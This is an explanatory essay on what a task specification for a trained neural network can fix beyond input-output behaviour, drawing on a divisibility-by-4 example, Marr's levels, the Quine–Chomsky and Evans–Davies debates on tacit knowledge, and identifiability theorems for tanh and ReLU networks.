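# What a task specification for a trained AI system can fix beyond its input-output behaviour

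## The three parts of a task specification: target, regularities and process

In machine learning, a task specification is a statement of what a trained system must do, together with the training signals that should enforce it. Specifications matter for neural networks because nobody writes a network's procedure by hand. A programmer writes the steps for sorting a list of names, whereas a developer who trains a network supplies examples or a way of scoring answers. An automatic search then adjusts the network until its answers score well. The trained network may use steps that the developer never thought of.

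CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of policy briefs from Georgetown University, describes specification as conveying to a system what its designers want it to do. Some tasks, such as picking out the tiles of a picture that contain a traffic light, are fairly easy to describe precisely, but many others are not.

Most task specifications state only which output a system should give for each input. But a developer may also care what the output is based on or how the system reaches it, so a full specification can have three parts. The target is the required pairing of inputs with outputs, or the input-output function. A regularity is a pattern or body of information that the system relies on to get from inputs to outputs. The process is the steps and internal representations by which the system computes its output. The regularities and process that a trained system actually uses make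 up its internal strategy, and a developer who specifies only the target may leave much of that strategy open.

### How training works, and what the loss leaves out

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and an offset, applies a simple function to the total, and passes the result to the next layer.

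Training starts from a set of inputs with known right answers. The training program runs the network on some of these and computes a loss, a single number that grows as the outputs move away from the right answers. Calculus then gives the gradient, which records for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

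new weight = old weight − η × (gradient of the loss for that weight)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Repeating the step many times gradually lowers the loss toward a minimum (*An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists*, 2025). The procedure does not specify which features the network should use. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) introduces the subject with an imaginary network that sorts animals by their hands, legs and hair, but warns that this is a caricature. Real networks find patterns in the data without being told what to look for, and people afterwards perceive those patterns as features.

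Suppose the written specification is one sentence: answer yes if a whole number is divisible by 4, and no otherwise. This sentence can affect the weights only through the loss, so the loss has to represent the rule.

Grosse's lecture notes *Training a Classifier* show why gradient descent cannot use the share of wrong answers, the obvious choice of loss. A tiny change to one weight almost never flips an answer, so the error rate stays the same, the gradient is zero, and the weights do not move. Developers therefore use a surrogate loss, which they trust less as a measure of success but can optimise more easily. A common choice is cross-entropy. If the right answer is yes and the network gives "yes" a probability of y, the loss on that example is −log y. A network that puts the probability at 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and one that puts it at 0.00001 has a loss of 11.5. Both count as one mistake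 in the error rate, but cross-entropy is lower for the network closer to the right answer, which gives gradient descent a direction to follow.

The substitution may lose little on the training examples themselves. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) observes of another surrogate, the square loss, that a network which brings it to zero also makes no classification errors, but this guarantee covers only the examples in the sum. The written sentence applied to every whole number, while the loss applies only to a finite list of them, and its formula contains no term for the digits the network relied on or the steps it took.

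In language models, the stand-in has visibly affected behaviour. Their main training objective is to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a piece of text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. The likely reason is that "30" is more common than "29" in ordinary text, which matters for predicting text but not for counting.

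Stating a requirement is different from enforcing it. A developer states a requirement by writing it down, and enforces it by arranging training so that something penalises or prevents a violation. Writing "Use only the last two digits" in a design document does not change the model's weights if no training signal reflects it. Deleting all the other digits from the inputs would enforce the same requirement even if nobody had written it down. CSET similarly distinguishes conveying a desired behaviour from incentivising it. In 2018 a team at the AI company DeepMind made a finer division, which Analytics India Magazine summarised: the ideal specification is what the designers wish for, the design specification is the blueprint they build from, and the revealed specification is the behaviour that results.

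### Four ways to decide whether a number is divisible by 4

The divisibility task is small enough to work through completely. If a number in decimal notation has tens digit t and units digit u, only 10t + u affects whether it is divisible by 4, because the higher digits contribute a multiple of 100, which is also a multiple of 4. Since 8t is a multiple of 4 too, 10t + u can be reduced to 2t + u. The number is therefore divisible by 4 exactly when (2t + u) mod 4, the remainder when 2t + u is divided by 4, is zero.

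Suppose every number in the training set happens to have an even tens digit t, as 128, 5,461 and 7,304 do. Then 2t is a multiple of 4, so the units digit alone determines whether the number is divisible by 4. A network that answers yes whenever the last digit is 0, 4 or 8 will never make a mistake in training. But when the tens digit is odd, the multiples of 4 end in 2 or 6, so the network wrongly accepts 14 and rejects 16. It is wrong for all five even final digits and right for all five odd ones, so it is right on half of these numbers and 75% of all numbers.

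Long division, which works from left to right and carries a remainder, avoids such mistakes. For 7,316 the remainders are 3, 1, 3 and 0, so the number is divisible by 4. If the hundreds digit is changed to give 7,416, the remainders become 3, 2, 1 and 0. The hundreds digit, which the last-two-digits rule ignores, affects the intermediate remainders, but its effect cancels out before the end.

A system could also apply the last-two-digits rule in more than one way. It could store a table of the 100 possible endings, from 00 to 99, each with its answer, and look up 16. Or it could compute 2 × 1 + 6 = 8 and find that 8 is divisible by 4. Both methods use the same information but process it differently.

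| Strategy | Information used | Process | Correct when the tens digit is even | Correct on all numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit is 0, 4 or 8 | Units digit | Compare with three digits | 100% | 75% |
| Long division | Every digit | Carry a remainder from left to right | 100% | 100% |
| Table of endings | Last two digits | Look up one of 100 stored answers | 100% | 100% |
| Sum | Last two digits | Compute (2t + u) mod 4 | 100% | 100% |

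Some differences in strategy produce wrong outputs on new inputs. Anyone who suspects the shortcut can test it on 14 and 16, and researchers have found real networks using similar shortcuts. Other differences never affect the output. Long division, the table and the sum agree on every whole number, so testing more numbers will not tell them apart.

### Marr's levels and the neglected "why"

Cognitive science has a standard account of the difference between what a system computes and how it computes it. Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who worked on vision, argued that fully understanding an information-processing machine requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

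The top level is what the device does and why. The register adds, so it maps the pair (3, 4) to 7. It adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and buying an item and then returning it for a refund should cost nothing overall. The middle level is how the register adds, which includes a representation for the numbers, such as Arabic numerals, and an algorithm that works on it, such as adding digit by digit and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware, which may differ even when the algorithm is the same, as when a child adds with a pencil and the register adds with transistors.

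Marr stressed that the choice of representation makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background. Thirty-seven, for example, is 37 in Arabic numerals and 100101 in binary. This choice can change how much work the divisibility task takes. In binary, a number is a multiple of 4 exactly when it ends in 00, so the last two digits of 100100 are enough to show that 36 is a multiple of 4, without adding or looking anything up.

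A target corresponds to the "what" in Marr's top level, and a process to his middle level. An account can be right about the target even if none of it is true of the process. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that this may apply to theories that describe human thought with symbols and rules. Such a theory could correctly describe the problem people solve, while the mechanism that solves it resembles a neural network and only approximates the rules. Marr's scheme has no separate level for regularities, but the philosopher Christopher Peacocke later proposed a "level 1.5" for the information a system draws on.

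Marr noted that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of information, which qualifies the claim that some differences never show in the output. If the hundreds digit of 7,316 is smudged, long division stops, while the table and the sum carry on. But a smudged numeral is no longer one of the task's inputs. The three methods remain indistinguishable by their outputs on whole numbers when every step is carried out correctly.

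Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, complain that most commentators address only the "what" and not the "why". On their reading, the "why" concerns physical facts about the environment, which limit the functions that would do the job. In a companion paper, they work through an example from stereo vision. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two eyes' images, and the brain uses the discrepancy to judge depth. It must first match each element in the left image with one in the right. With four elements in each image, there are 16 possible pairs, and only four are correct. The function that Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio proposed satisfies two conditions: no element has more than one partner, and the discrepancy varies smoothly almost everywhere.

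Those conditions are justified because a point on a surface occupies one place at a time and matter comes in objects with mostly smooth surfaces. Nothing in the images justifies them. In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel imagine a world of spiky surfaces. A visual system there could compute exactly the same function, but it would not match up the images. The function is appropriate only because of a fact about our world that no description of the function includes.

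This is one interpretation among several, and Shagrir and Bechtel admit that Marr's own remarks about the top level are brief and somewhat vague. It also fits the cash register a little awkwardly, because the rules of shopping are conventions, not physical facts. But the neglect they complain of is real. They cite the philosopher William Ramsey, who describes the top level as typically an input-output function, and Frances Egan, who holds that it specifies only a mathematical function. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) defines it by a system's goal, its inputs and outputs, and the mathematics that expresses the goal. In September 2026, *From cacophony to hierarchy*, which presents a framework for assessing AI consciousness, glossed Marr's top level as "Input-output function; what the system does". The full version survives in *surprisal is Not a Theory*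 (2026), a critique of a theory of language processing, which says that a top-level theory must explain, among other things, why the computation is appropriate.

A developer writing a specification usually knows why they want a function, and does not have to reconstruct the reasons from the evolutionary record. Cooper and Peebles (2015), in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, recommend treating "what" and "why" as independent questions where possible, because answers to "why" usually appeal to background theories such as evolution and are more speculative. That advice seems sensible for studying the brain but applies poorly to writing a specification.

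In the divisibility task, the last two digits suffice because 100 is a multiple of 4. This depends on decimal notation, and the rule would fail in base nine, where the third digit from the right counts 81s. The shortcut of checking only the last digit works when the tens digit is even, because that digit then contributes a multiple of 20, which is always a multiple of 4. Every number in the training set has an even tens digit, but only half of the numbers outside it do. A list of training numbers with their correct answers is compatible with either reason. A developer who writes "because 100 is a multiple of 4" adds information missing from the list, that the tens digit matters and the hundreds digit does not.

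### A specification as a set of systems

Marr's rules for the cash register each exclude some ways of combining prices, but addition is not the only operation that satisfies them all, at least if they are taken as the algebraic conditions he names: a zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses. On that reading, he was wrong to call it a mathematical theorem that together they define addition. Suppose the bill for two items priced x and y is the cube root of x³ + y³. An item priced at zero leaves the bill unchanged, order and grouping make no difference, and −x cancels x, so this operation meets all four conditions. But it would charge about $4.50 for a three-dollar item and a four-dollar item together. Excluding it requires a further condition, for instance that two one-dollar items cost two dollars.

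Specifications for trained systems behave in the same way. Picture every possible system that takes in a whole number and gives back yes or no. A specification picks out the set of systems that satisfy it, and each added requirement either removes some members or leaves the set as it was. If T is the set with the right outputs, R the set that relies on the right regularities and P the set that follows the right process, then

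T ⊇ T ∩ R ⊇ T ∩ R ∩ P

where ⊇ means "contains" and ∩ means "the systems in both". Requiring correct answers only for numbers with an even tens digit keeps all four strategies in the table. Requiring correct answers for every number removes the shortcut. A requirement to rely on nothing but the last two digits removes long division, and a requirement to compute the sum removes the stored table.

The sets can be very large. Of the 100 possible endings, 50 have an even tens digit. A training set that covers only those 50 leaves two possible answers for each of the other 50, so 2⁵⁰ different functions of the last two digits, more than a thousand trillion, fit the training data perfectly. Specifying the answer for every number leaves only one function, but different systems can still compute it, as the table and the sum do. This situation, in which several internal strategies satisfy the same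 specification, is called underdetermination.

Behaviour also failed to single out a process in a medical diagnosis task. Cooper and Peebles describe simulations of people learning to diagnose virtual patients by asking about symptoms. Three kinds of model reproduced the main features of the learners' behaviour: one updated probabilities, one strengthened links between symptoms and diseases, and one tested hypotheses. The evidence is weaker than in the arithmetic case, because the models matched only the key effects and each needed its own adjustments to fit, such as a bias toward confirming evidence in one and a memory that decays in another.

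Hamrick and Mohamed discuss a case in which critics wanted a narrower specification than the developers had given. They complained that DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games, did not really know what a paddle or a ball is. Hamrick and Mohamed reply that DQN's goal was to maximise the score, not to discover objects. If designers care whether the system understands objects, they can make discovering objects part of the objective.

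Added requirements can also clash. No system can satisfy both "be right about every number" and "rely only on the last digit", because 12 and 22 share a last digit but need different answers. A complete list of steps settles both the outputs and the information used, so it would make the rest of the specification redundant. Developers can rarely write such a list for a task worth training a network on, because if they could, they could program the system directly instead.

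The set that a developer states can differ from the set that training enforces. With the even-tens training set, the sentence about divisibility excludes the shortcut, but the loss does not, because a network with the shortcut reaches as low a loss as one that computes the sum. Rewording the sentence does not change this unless some part of the training changes too.

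## Why identical outputs do not show identical knowledge

Long division, the table and the sum give the same answer for every whole number, but a reader can see from the written steps that they are different procedures. We can't read the steps a person goes through to understand a sentence. From the 1960s on, philosophers and linguists disagreed about whether it makes sense to say that a speaker follows one set of rules rather than another that gives the same results.

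### Quine's challenge and Chomsky's reply

The linguist Noam Chomsky held that English speakers have tacit knowledge of a grammar, meaning knowledge they use but cannot state. A grammar in his sense is a finite set of rules that generates every well-formed sentence and gives each one a tree showing how its words group into phrases.

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, objected with a parable about Danish schoolboys. Boys at one school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and boys at another learn it from a streamlined modern one. The two grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they generate the same infinite set of sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, in that they describe it correctly, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Guiding is causal, and for Quine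 a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Native speakers learned from neither book, so both grammars fit their speech without guiding it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives a similar example, in which equations describe how a cyclist rounds a corner but the cyclist does not need to know them.

Chomsky wanted a category between behaviour that merely fits a rule and behaviour guided by a rule the speaker can state. In this category, speakers follow a rule without being able to state it.

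1. Two different grammars can generate the same sentences.
2. A native speaker's judgements about which sentences are well formed agree equally with both.
3. If the speaker follows one of the grammars and not the other, the difference must show somewhere in how the speaker is disposed to behave.
4. Judgements about which sentences are well formed are the only behaviour that bears on the question.
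5. So nothing settles which grammar the speaker follows.

Quine supported premise 1 with the example of mathematics, where different sets of axioms often yield the same theorems. He admitted that the two real grammars in his parable disagree at some points. Premise 2 follows from premise 1, and premise 3 is his demand on anyone who talks of implicit guidance. But he did not assert premise 4. He suggested that the relevant behaviour might include a readiness to accept certain inferences or transformations of a sentence, and he allowed that further inquiry could convince him that one grammar is implicit in the speaker's mind. His own claim was weaker than 5. He held that it is unclear what Chomsky's doctrine means until someone states what other behaviour would count.

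Quine thought that asking the speakers would not help. Suppose one grammar divides a phrase ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. A linguist could ask native speakers which division is the real one, but their answer would be hard to interpret because the linguist does not yet know what "real" means in that question.

Chomsky replied, in several books of the 1970s and 1980s, that linguists have much more evidence than lists of well-formed sentences. The phrase "old men and women" can mean that only the men are old or that everyone is, and only a grammar that allows both groupings explains this. If all children start with the same capacity for learning language, a fact about Japanese may also show something about that capacity, and so help to decide between two grammars of English. Where the evidence runs out, Chomsky saw only the uncertainty found in every science. Astronomers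 infer what happens inside the sun from the light that leaves its surface, and nobody concludes that there is no fact about the interior.

The first part of this reply gives Quine much of what he asked for. Someone who hears "old men and women" in the wider sense will infer that the women are old, and a disposition to draw inferences is the kind of evidence Quine proposed. The remaining disagreement concerns premise 3. Quine wanted a behavioural criterion to give the claim its meaning, whereas Chomsky wanted only evidence for a claim about something inside the speaker. King (2019), in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky won the exchange, and argues against it. Slezak (2007), in *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’*, says the status of tacit knowledge is still heatedly disputed, and blames deep misunderstandings.

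### Evans's hundred sentences

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans described the kind of evidence that Quine had found missing, using a language small enough to write out in full. The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. If a refers to John and F means "is bald", then Fa is true exactly when John is bald.

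Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, compares two theories of this language. T1 has a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of one whole sentence. T2 has twenty-one axioms. Ten give the reference of each name, ten give the condition under which an object satisfies each predicate, and the last is the rule that a sentence is true if and only if the object named satisfies the predicate. Every axiom of T1 follows from T2, so a speaker who relied on T1 and one who relied on T2 would agree about the meaning of all hundred sentences.

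Evans proposed that tacit knowledge of an axiom is a disposition. His definition, slightly simplified, has the following form. A speaker tacitly knows that a refers to John if and only if the speaker has a disposition such that:

for every predicate Φ and condition Ψ, if the speaker tacitly knows that an object satisfies Φ exactly when it is Ψ, and hears Φa, then the speaker will judge that the utterance is true if and only if John is Ψ.

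Evans took a disposition to be a state of the speaker that causes a pattern in what the speaker does, not just the pattern itself. On this account, a speaker who knows T1 has a hundred separate states, while a speaker who knows T2 has twenty, one for each word, and each of the twenty helps explain the speaker's reaction to ten sentences.

The difference should show up during learning. Ten of the hundred sentences, such as Fa, Gb and Hc, can together contain every word once. A learner who works out from these what each word contributes will understand the other ninety on first hearing, while a learner who stores sentences one at a time will understand only the ten.

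Damage should reveal it as well. If a T2 speaker loses the state for the name a, they can no longer understand any of the ten sentences containing a. If they lose the states for both a and F, they lose nineteen sentences, since Fa contains both. A T1 speaker can lose any single sentence and keep the rest. If an illness removed ten of this speaker's sentences at random, the chance that all ten shared a word would be about one in 870 billion, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten sentences from a hundred and only 20 of them fit this pattern. A patient who lost exactly the ten sentences containing a would therefore be strong evidence against a hundred independent entries.

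This evidence is observable behaviour, so it answers Quine better than an appeal to what speakers have "in mind". However, it addresses an easier question than his. English speakers could not have memorised every sentence separately, and Quine agreed that they must have some habit of building sentences from parts. He asked which of two such habits they have. The same method might help there, because a speaker who treats AB as a unit could learn it or lose it as a unit. But Evans's example does not guarantee that every pair of rival grammars would differ in this way.

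### Davies and the common cause

Because patterns of loss can mislead, the philosopher Martin Davies tightened Evans's account in 1987. He required the causes of a speaker's judgements to mirror the derivations in the theory. In T2 the derivations for all ten sentences containing a (Fa, Ga, Ha and so on) use the axiom for a. A speaker with tacit knowledge of T2 must therefore have a single state that is a common cause of the right judgements about all ten. Heal (1994) called Davies's version the best account of tacit knowledge then available.

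A common cause is not enough by itself. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a post on the philosophy blog In the Space of Reasons, recounts one of Davies's own examples that shows this. A speaker relies on T1 and stores the hundred results in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which are fed by two types of nutrient. If the supply along one row fails, the ten sentences in that row disappear together, exactly as if the speaker had forgotten a word. But the speaker never had an entry for the word. The sentences disappear together because their cells share a supply line, which works the same way whatever the cells contain.

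Davies therefore added a test of revision. Suppose a speaker learns that the name *a* refers to Harry, not John. A T2 speaker who corrects the entry for *a* will immediately understand all ten sentences containing it differently, whereas a speaker with a grid of separate results must correct ten cells.

| | T1: a hundred separate entries | T1 stored in a grid with shared supply | T2: entries for words and a rule |
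|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences understood when learning is complete | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentences understood after learning ten that contain every word once | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Typical loss from one failure | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 10 sentences |
| Corrections needed if a refers to someone else | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Davies also used revision to separate T2 from a much closer rival, T3, which has no separate rule for combining words. Instead, each of T3's ten predicate axioms covers how its predicate combines with a name. Under the axiom for F, a sentence combining F with any name is true if and only if the person named is bald. T3 has twenty axioms and T2 has twenty-one, and Davies asked whether a 5% difference could matter. Losing a word has the same effect under both theories. But suppose speakers began to use every sentence that combines a name and a predicate to deny what it had previously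 asserted. A T2 speaker could adapt by changing one rule, while a T3 speaker would have to change all ten predicate axioms.

In the Space of Reasons questions whether revision solves the problem it is meant to solve. If an arrangement of supply lines can imitate the loss of an axiom, a more elaborate one might imitate the axiom's revision. To rule that out, Davies would need to explain what makes a cause informational, and the post expresses doubt that he can. The objection doesn't weaken revision as evidence of tacit knowledge, since imitating revision would take something far more contrived than a shared supply line, but it does count against defining tacit knowledge in terms of revision.

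### Information without an algorithm, and two kinds of equivalence

The T1 and T2 speakers differ in the information they draw on, which is a coarser difference than one of algorithm. In *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, Peacocke (1986) placed this difference at a separate level, 1.5, between the top two of Marr's levels, the function and the algorithm. A description at level 1.5 specifies the information a system draws on to compute its function, but not the order in which the system uses that information or the form in which it stores it.

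One T2 speaker might identify the name first and then the predicate, another might do the reverse, and a third might handle both at once. These three algorithms share one description at level 1.5. The T1 speaker has a different description, because no entry in that speaker's list concerns the word "a" alone. Two systems can also use the same part of a problem but rely on different knowledge. In the divisibility task, the table of endings and the sum both use the same two digits, but the table relies on a hundred stored facts about particular endings, while the sum relies on a general fact about what the tens digit contributes.

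The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a finer distinction in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if they also do so with the same algorithm, made up of the same basic operations. Even T2 speakers are therefore not strongly equivalent if they look up their words in a different order.

Pylyshyn allowed several kinds of evidence for strong equivalence, including the time a system takes and the errors it makes. Someone who uses long division to test for divisibility should need more time for a forty-digit number than for a four-digit one, while someone who looks only at the last two digits should not. Their mistakes should also differ. A person who misremembers the table's entry for 76 will be wrong about every number ending in 76, whereas a slip in long division can happen with any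 number.

Timing might also reveal something about Evans's speakers. Suppose that a speaker looks up a predicate, then a name, and then combines them, and that each step takes a fixed time. Then

time(Fa) + time(Gb) = time(Ga) + time(Fb)

because both sides contain the same two predicates, the same two names and two acts of combining. A speaker with a hundred unconnected entries has no reason to satisfy this equation, since each sentence could have its own speed. The grid, however, causes trouble here too. If the speaker finds a cell by going first to its row and then to its column, the times will add up in the same way although every cell holds the meaning of a whole sentence.

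Pylyshyn held that response times indicate how the mind is built only if they do not shift when people's beliefs and goals change. In one set of experiments, people took longer to scan between two places on an imagined map when the places were farther apart. Some psychologists inferred that a mental image has something like spatial extent. Pylyshyn answered that the participants may simply have reproduced what they knew about scanning real maps.

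A weak equivalence can still be useful. Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, argues that identifying the function a system computes can explain a capacity even when nobody knows the mechanism. For example, people can hold their eyes still for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness. One theory is that a network in the brainstem acts as an integrator, adding up signals about eye velocity to keep track of eye position. Recognising the network as an integrator explains scattered observations and predicts new ones. Egan's opponents hold that a model explains only to the extent that it reveals the underlying causal structure. Her case for the value of the function is persuasive, but two integrators may still be built quite differently, and she does not claim otherwise.

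### When learning is over and nothing is damaged

Two healthy adults might both understand all hundred sentences, one relying on T1 and the other on T2. If neither has anything left to learn or has forgotten anything, we can fairly ask whether any difference between them remains.

How the two adults learned the language is poor evidence of what they do now. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the knowledge people use to learn a language to training wheels, which a cyclist discards after learning to ride. One adult might have started with words and a rule and then memorised each sentence through repetition, while the other might have memorised a hundred sentences first and noticed the pattern later. In both cases, the adult's history would suggest the wrong theory of what they do now.

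Unexercised dispositions are a better candidate. In the same paper as the schoolboys example, Quine defended dispositions against Chomsky, who had complained that his probability of uttering a given English sentence was indistinguishable from his probability of uttering a given Japanese one. Quine replied that a disposition makes sense only relative to circumstances, just as solubility concerns what happens in water. A sugar lump is soluble even if it never leaves the bowl. Likewise, a T2 speaker who is never injured would still lose ten sentences together if injured, and Evans's underlying states give that disposition a basis in the speaker's present condition.

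Such a disposition is harder to test without injuring anyone. An obvious experiment is to introduce an eleventh name, k, explain the single sentence Fk, and see whether the speaker understands Gk and Hk. The T2 speaker should, but so might an intelligent T1 speaker, who could notice the pattern in the hundred memorised sentences and work out the new ones. Success would show that the speaker can find the pattern when a new case requires it, but not that the speaker ordinarily uses it to understand Fa. Reaction times on ordinary sentences are more relevant, though a suitably arranged list can imitate those too.

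If every test of this kind gave the same result for both adults, they would differ only in the causes inside them. Evans thought that a satisfactory neurophysiological account would settle the matter. Wright believes this gets the order of evidence backwards, because we would use facts about learning and loss to decide which neurophysiological theory to accept. He has a point about method, because nobody could recognise a brain state as the entry for "a" without first knowing what such an entry does. But it does not follow that two speakers who pass the same tests must be in the same state.

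### Wright's doubts and the replies

In his main objection, Wright grants that the speakers differ but questions whether the difference has anything to do with meaning. We can add to T1, the plain list, the hypothesis that a single brain state contributes to the speaker's competence with every sentence containing *a*. The enlarged T1 explains the patterns of learning and loss as well as T2 does. It still has no axiom about what *a* refers to, so Wright sees no reason in this evidence to prefer T2.

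According to *In the Space of Reasons*, the philosopher Alexander Miller replied that a theory counts as a theory of meaning if the conditions for its success ensure that it yields meanings, whatever its axioms are about. The dispute is therefore partly about what to call a theory of meaning. On the narrower question of whether identical outputs show identical knowledge, anyone who adds the hypothesis about a shared state to T1, as Wright does, has already conceded that two speakers with the same outputs can differ in what produces them.

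Wright also noticed that Evans credits the T2 speaker with twenty states although T2 has twenty-one axioms. The axiom without a corresponding state is the rule for combining words. As Evans defines them, the dispositions for names and predicates already ensure that the speaker combines them correctly, so the rule needs no state of its own. But T2 cannot derive any sentence without that rule. The mismatch is a fault in Evans's definition, and it suggests that his account describes T3 better than T2.

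Wright also objects that Evans's account is circular, because it explains tacit knowledge of a name in terms of tacit knowledge of predicates, and tacit knowledge of a predicate in terms of tacit knowledge of names. He allows that our ordinary idea of understanding a word is circular in the same way, but he still expects a definition of a disposition to state what it is a disposition to do without presupposing other dispositions of the same kind.

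On the separate question of whether any of this is knowledge, Wright sides with Evans. A rat that avoids a food which once made it ill has a disposition to avoid it. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can use that belief in many other ways, such as keeping the food from children or giving it to an enemy. Knowing the axiom for *a* is like the rat's disposition, because it is used only to understand and produce sentences that contain *a*. Evans kept the phrase "tacit knowledge" but denied that it referred to a belief. *In the Space of Reasons* goes further and denies that it is knowledge at all, since it plays no part in the speaker's reasons. Waights Hickman's *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding* defends the opposite view, that speakers' knowledge of semantic principles is available to their reasoning.

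Wright's own proposal starts from homing pigeons. To explain how a pigeon gets home from an unfamiliar place, a theorist could devise a program that takes what the bird can sense and outputs a direction to fly. Researchers would then investigate how the bird embodies such a program. This explanation does not require the pigeon to believe the program's axioms or to have one brain state for each of them. A theory of meaning could explain speakers in the same way. It would have to be finite, because nobody understands how to build a device that holds infinitely many independent items of information.

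Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that this proposal presupposes the account of Evans and Davies instead of replacing it. The charge has some force, because many programs would bring a pigeon home, and to find out which one the bird embodies, an investigator would presumably have to look for causes in it that correspond in some way to the program's structure. Wright conceded that philosophers urgently needed to clarify what it is for a system to "embody" information, and he expected this to require someone unusually well informed about computation, psychology and neurophysiology.

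## How much the input-output function settles about the process

Many different programs would bring a pigeon home, partly because a program can be almost anything. The input-output function narrows down the process far more when the candidates are all neural networks of one form. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain assumptions, two such networks that compute exactly the same function must have the same weights, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the units. The weights determine every step a network takes, so in these cases the complete input-output function also determines the process.

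### Reading the weights from the outputs

The simplest case is a network that takes in one number x and gives back another, with a single layer of hidden units in between. Each hidden unit applies tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. With n hidden units, the network computes

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₙ tanh(bₙx + cₙ)

For each unit, b is the weight on the way in, c is the offset, and a is the weight on the way out.

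Swapping two units leaves f unchanged because it only reorders the sum. Flipping the signs of a unit's a, b and c also leaves f unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A network with n hidden units has n! orders and 2ⁿ choices of sign, so one with three hidden units has 6 × 8 = 48 equivalent versions. Reed and Marks (1999) calculate in *Neural Smithing* that a network with ten hidden units has 3.7 billion.

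Sussmann (1992) proved that these are the only equivalent versions if the network is minimal, meaning that no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates minimality in terms of the network's parameters. A network is not minimal exactly when some unit has a = 0, some unit has b = 0, or two units have b and c that are either both equal or both opposite in sign and equal in size. A unit with a = 0 contributes nothing, a unit with b = 0 contributes a constant that d could absorb, and two units with matching or opposite b and c could merge into one.

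Complex numbers make it easier to see why so much can be inferred from the function. The network's inputs are real, but the exact values of f on any stretch of the real line also determine what its formula gives for complex x. Along the imaginary axis, tanh behaves like the tangent function, which goes to infinity at regular intervals of π. Each hidden unit therefore produces a vertical column of points, called poles, where its output goes to infinity. For the unit a tanh(bx + c), the column crosses the real line at −c/b, the poles are π/|b| apart, and f blows up near each one with a strength of a/b.

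For example, the unit 3 tanh(2x − 4) has a column of poles that crosses the real line at 2. The poles are π/2 apart and have strength 1.5. An observer who knows these three values can work out which units of the form a tanh(bx + c) would produce them. The spacing gives b = 2 or b = −2, the position gives c = −2b, and the strength gives a = 1.5b. The unit must therefore be 3 tanh(2x − 4) or −3 tanh(−2x + 4), which are the same function written with opposite signs for a, b and c. If several units have columns in different places, the observer can do this for each of them, which leaves only the sign flips and the order of the units undetermined.

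Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, proved a similar result for networks with any number of layers. Fefferman and Markel sketch the argument in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. Near a pole of a first-layer unit, the unit's output takes arbitrarily large values, so a second-layer unit that receives it has infinitely many poles nearby. The poles of each layer therefore accumulate around those of the layer before, and the number of levels in this nested pattern gives the number of layers. An observer who knows only that a black box contains a layered tanh network could in principle work out the number of layers, the number of units in each, and every weight, up to reordering and sign changes.

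Fefferman's theorem assumes that no weight is zero, that the offsets within a layer are nonzero and differ in absolute value, and that the ratios of certain weights avoid simple fractions. The last condition prevents two regular series of poles from merging, as the odd and even integers together are indistinguishable from a single series of all the integers. Weights drawn at random satisfy all these conditions with probability 1. Fefferman wanted minimal conditions, and *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) reports a full resolution of that question for tanh.

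### ReLU networks and the freedom to rescale

Instead of tanh, many networks use a simpler function called ReLU, max(0, u), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Flipping signs no longer preserves the output, but rescaling does. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and offset while halving its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged, so 3 max(0, 2x − 4) equals 1.5 max(0, 4x − 8). Every ReLU network therefore has infinitely many equivalent versions, but they differ only in scale, like the same length written in metres and in centimetres.

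Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, asked whether reordering and rescaling units are the only ways to change a ReLU network's weights without changing its function. They considered architectures whose layers never get wider between input and output. For each architecture, they constructed a network whose function almost no other network of that architecture can match, apart from copies with the units reordered and rescaled. This result is weaker than Sussmann's because it guarantees only one such network for each architecture.

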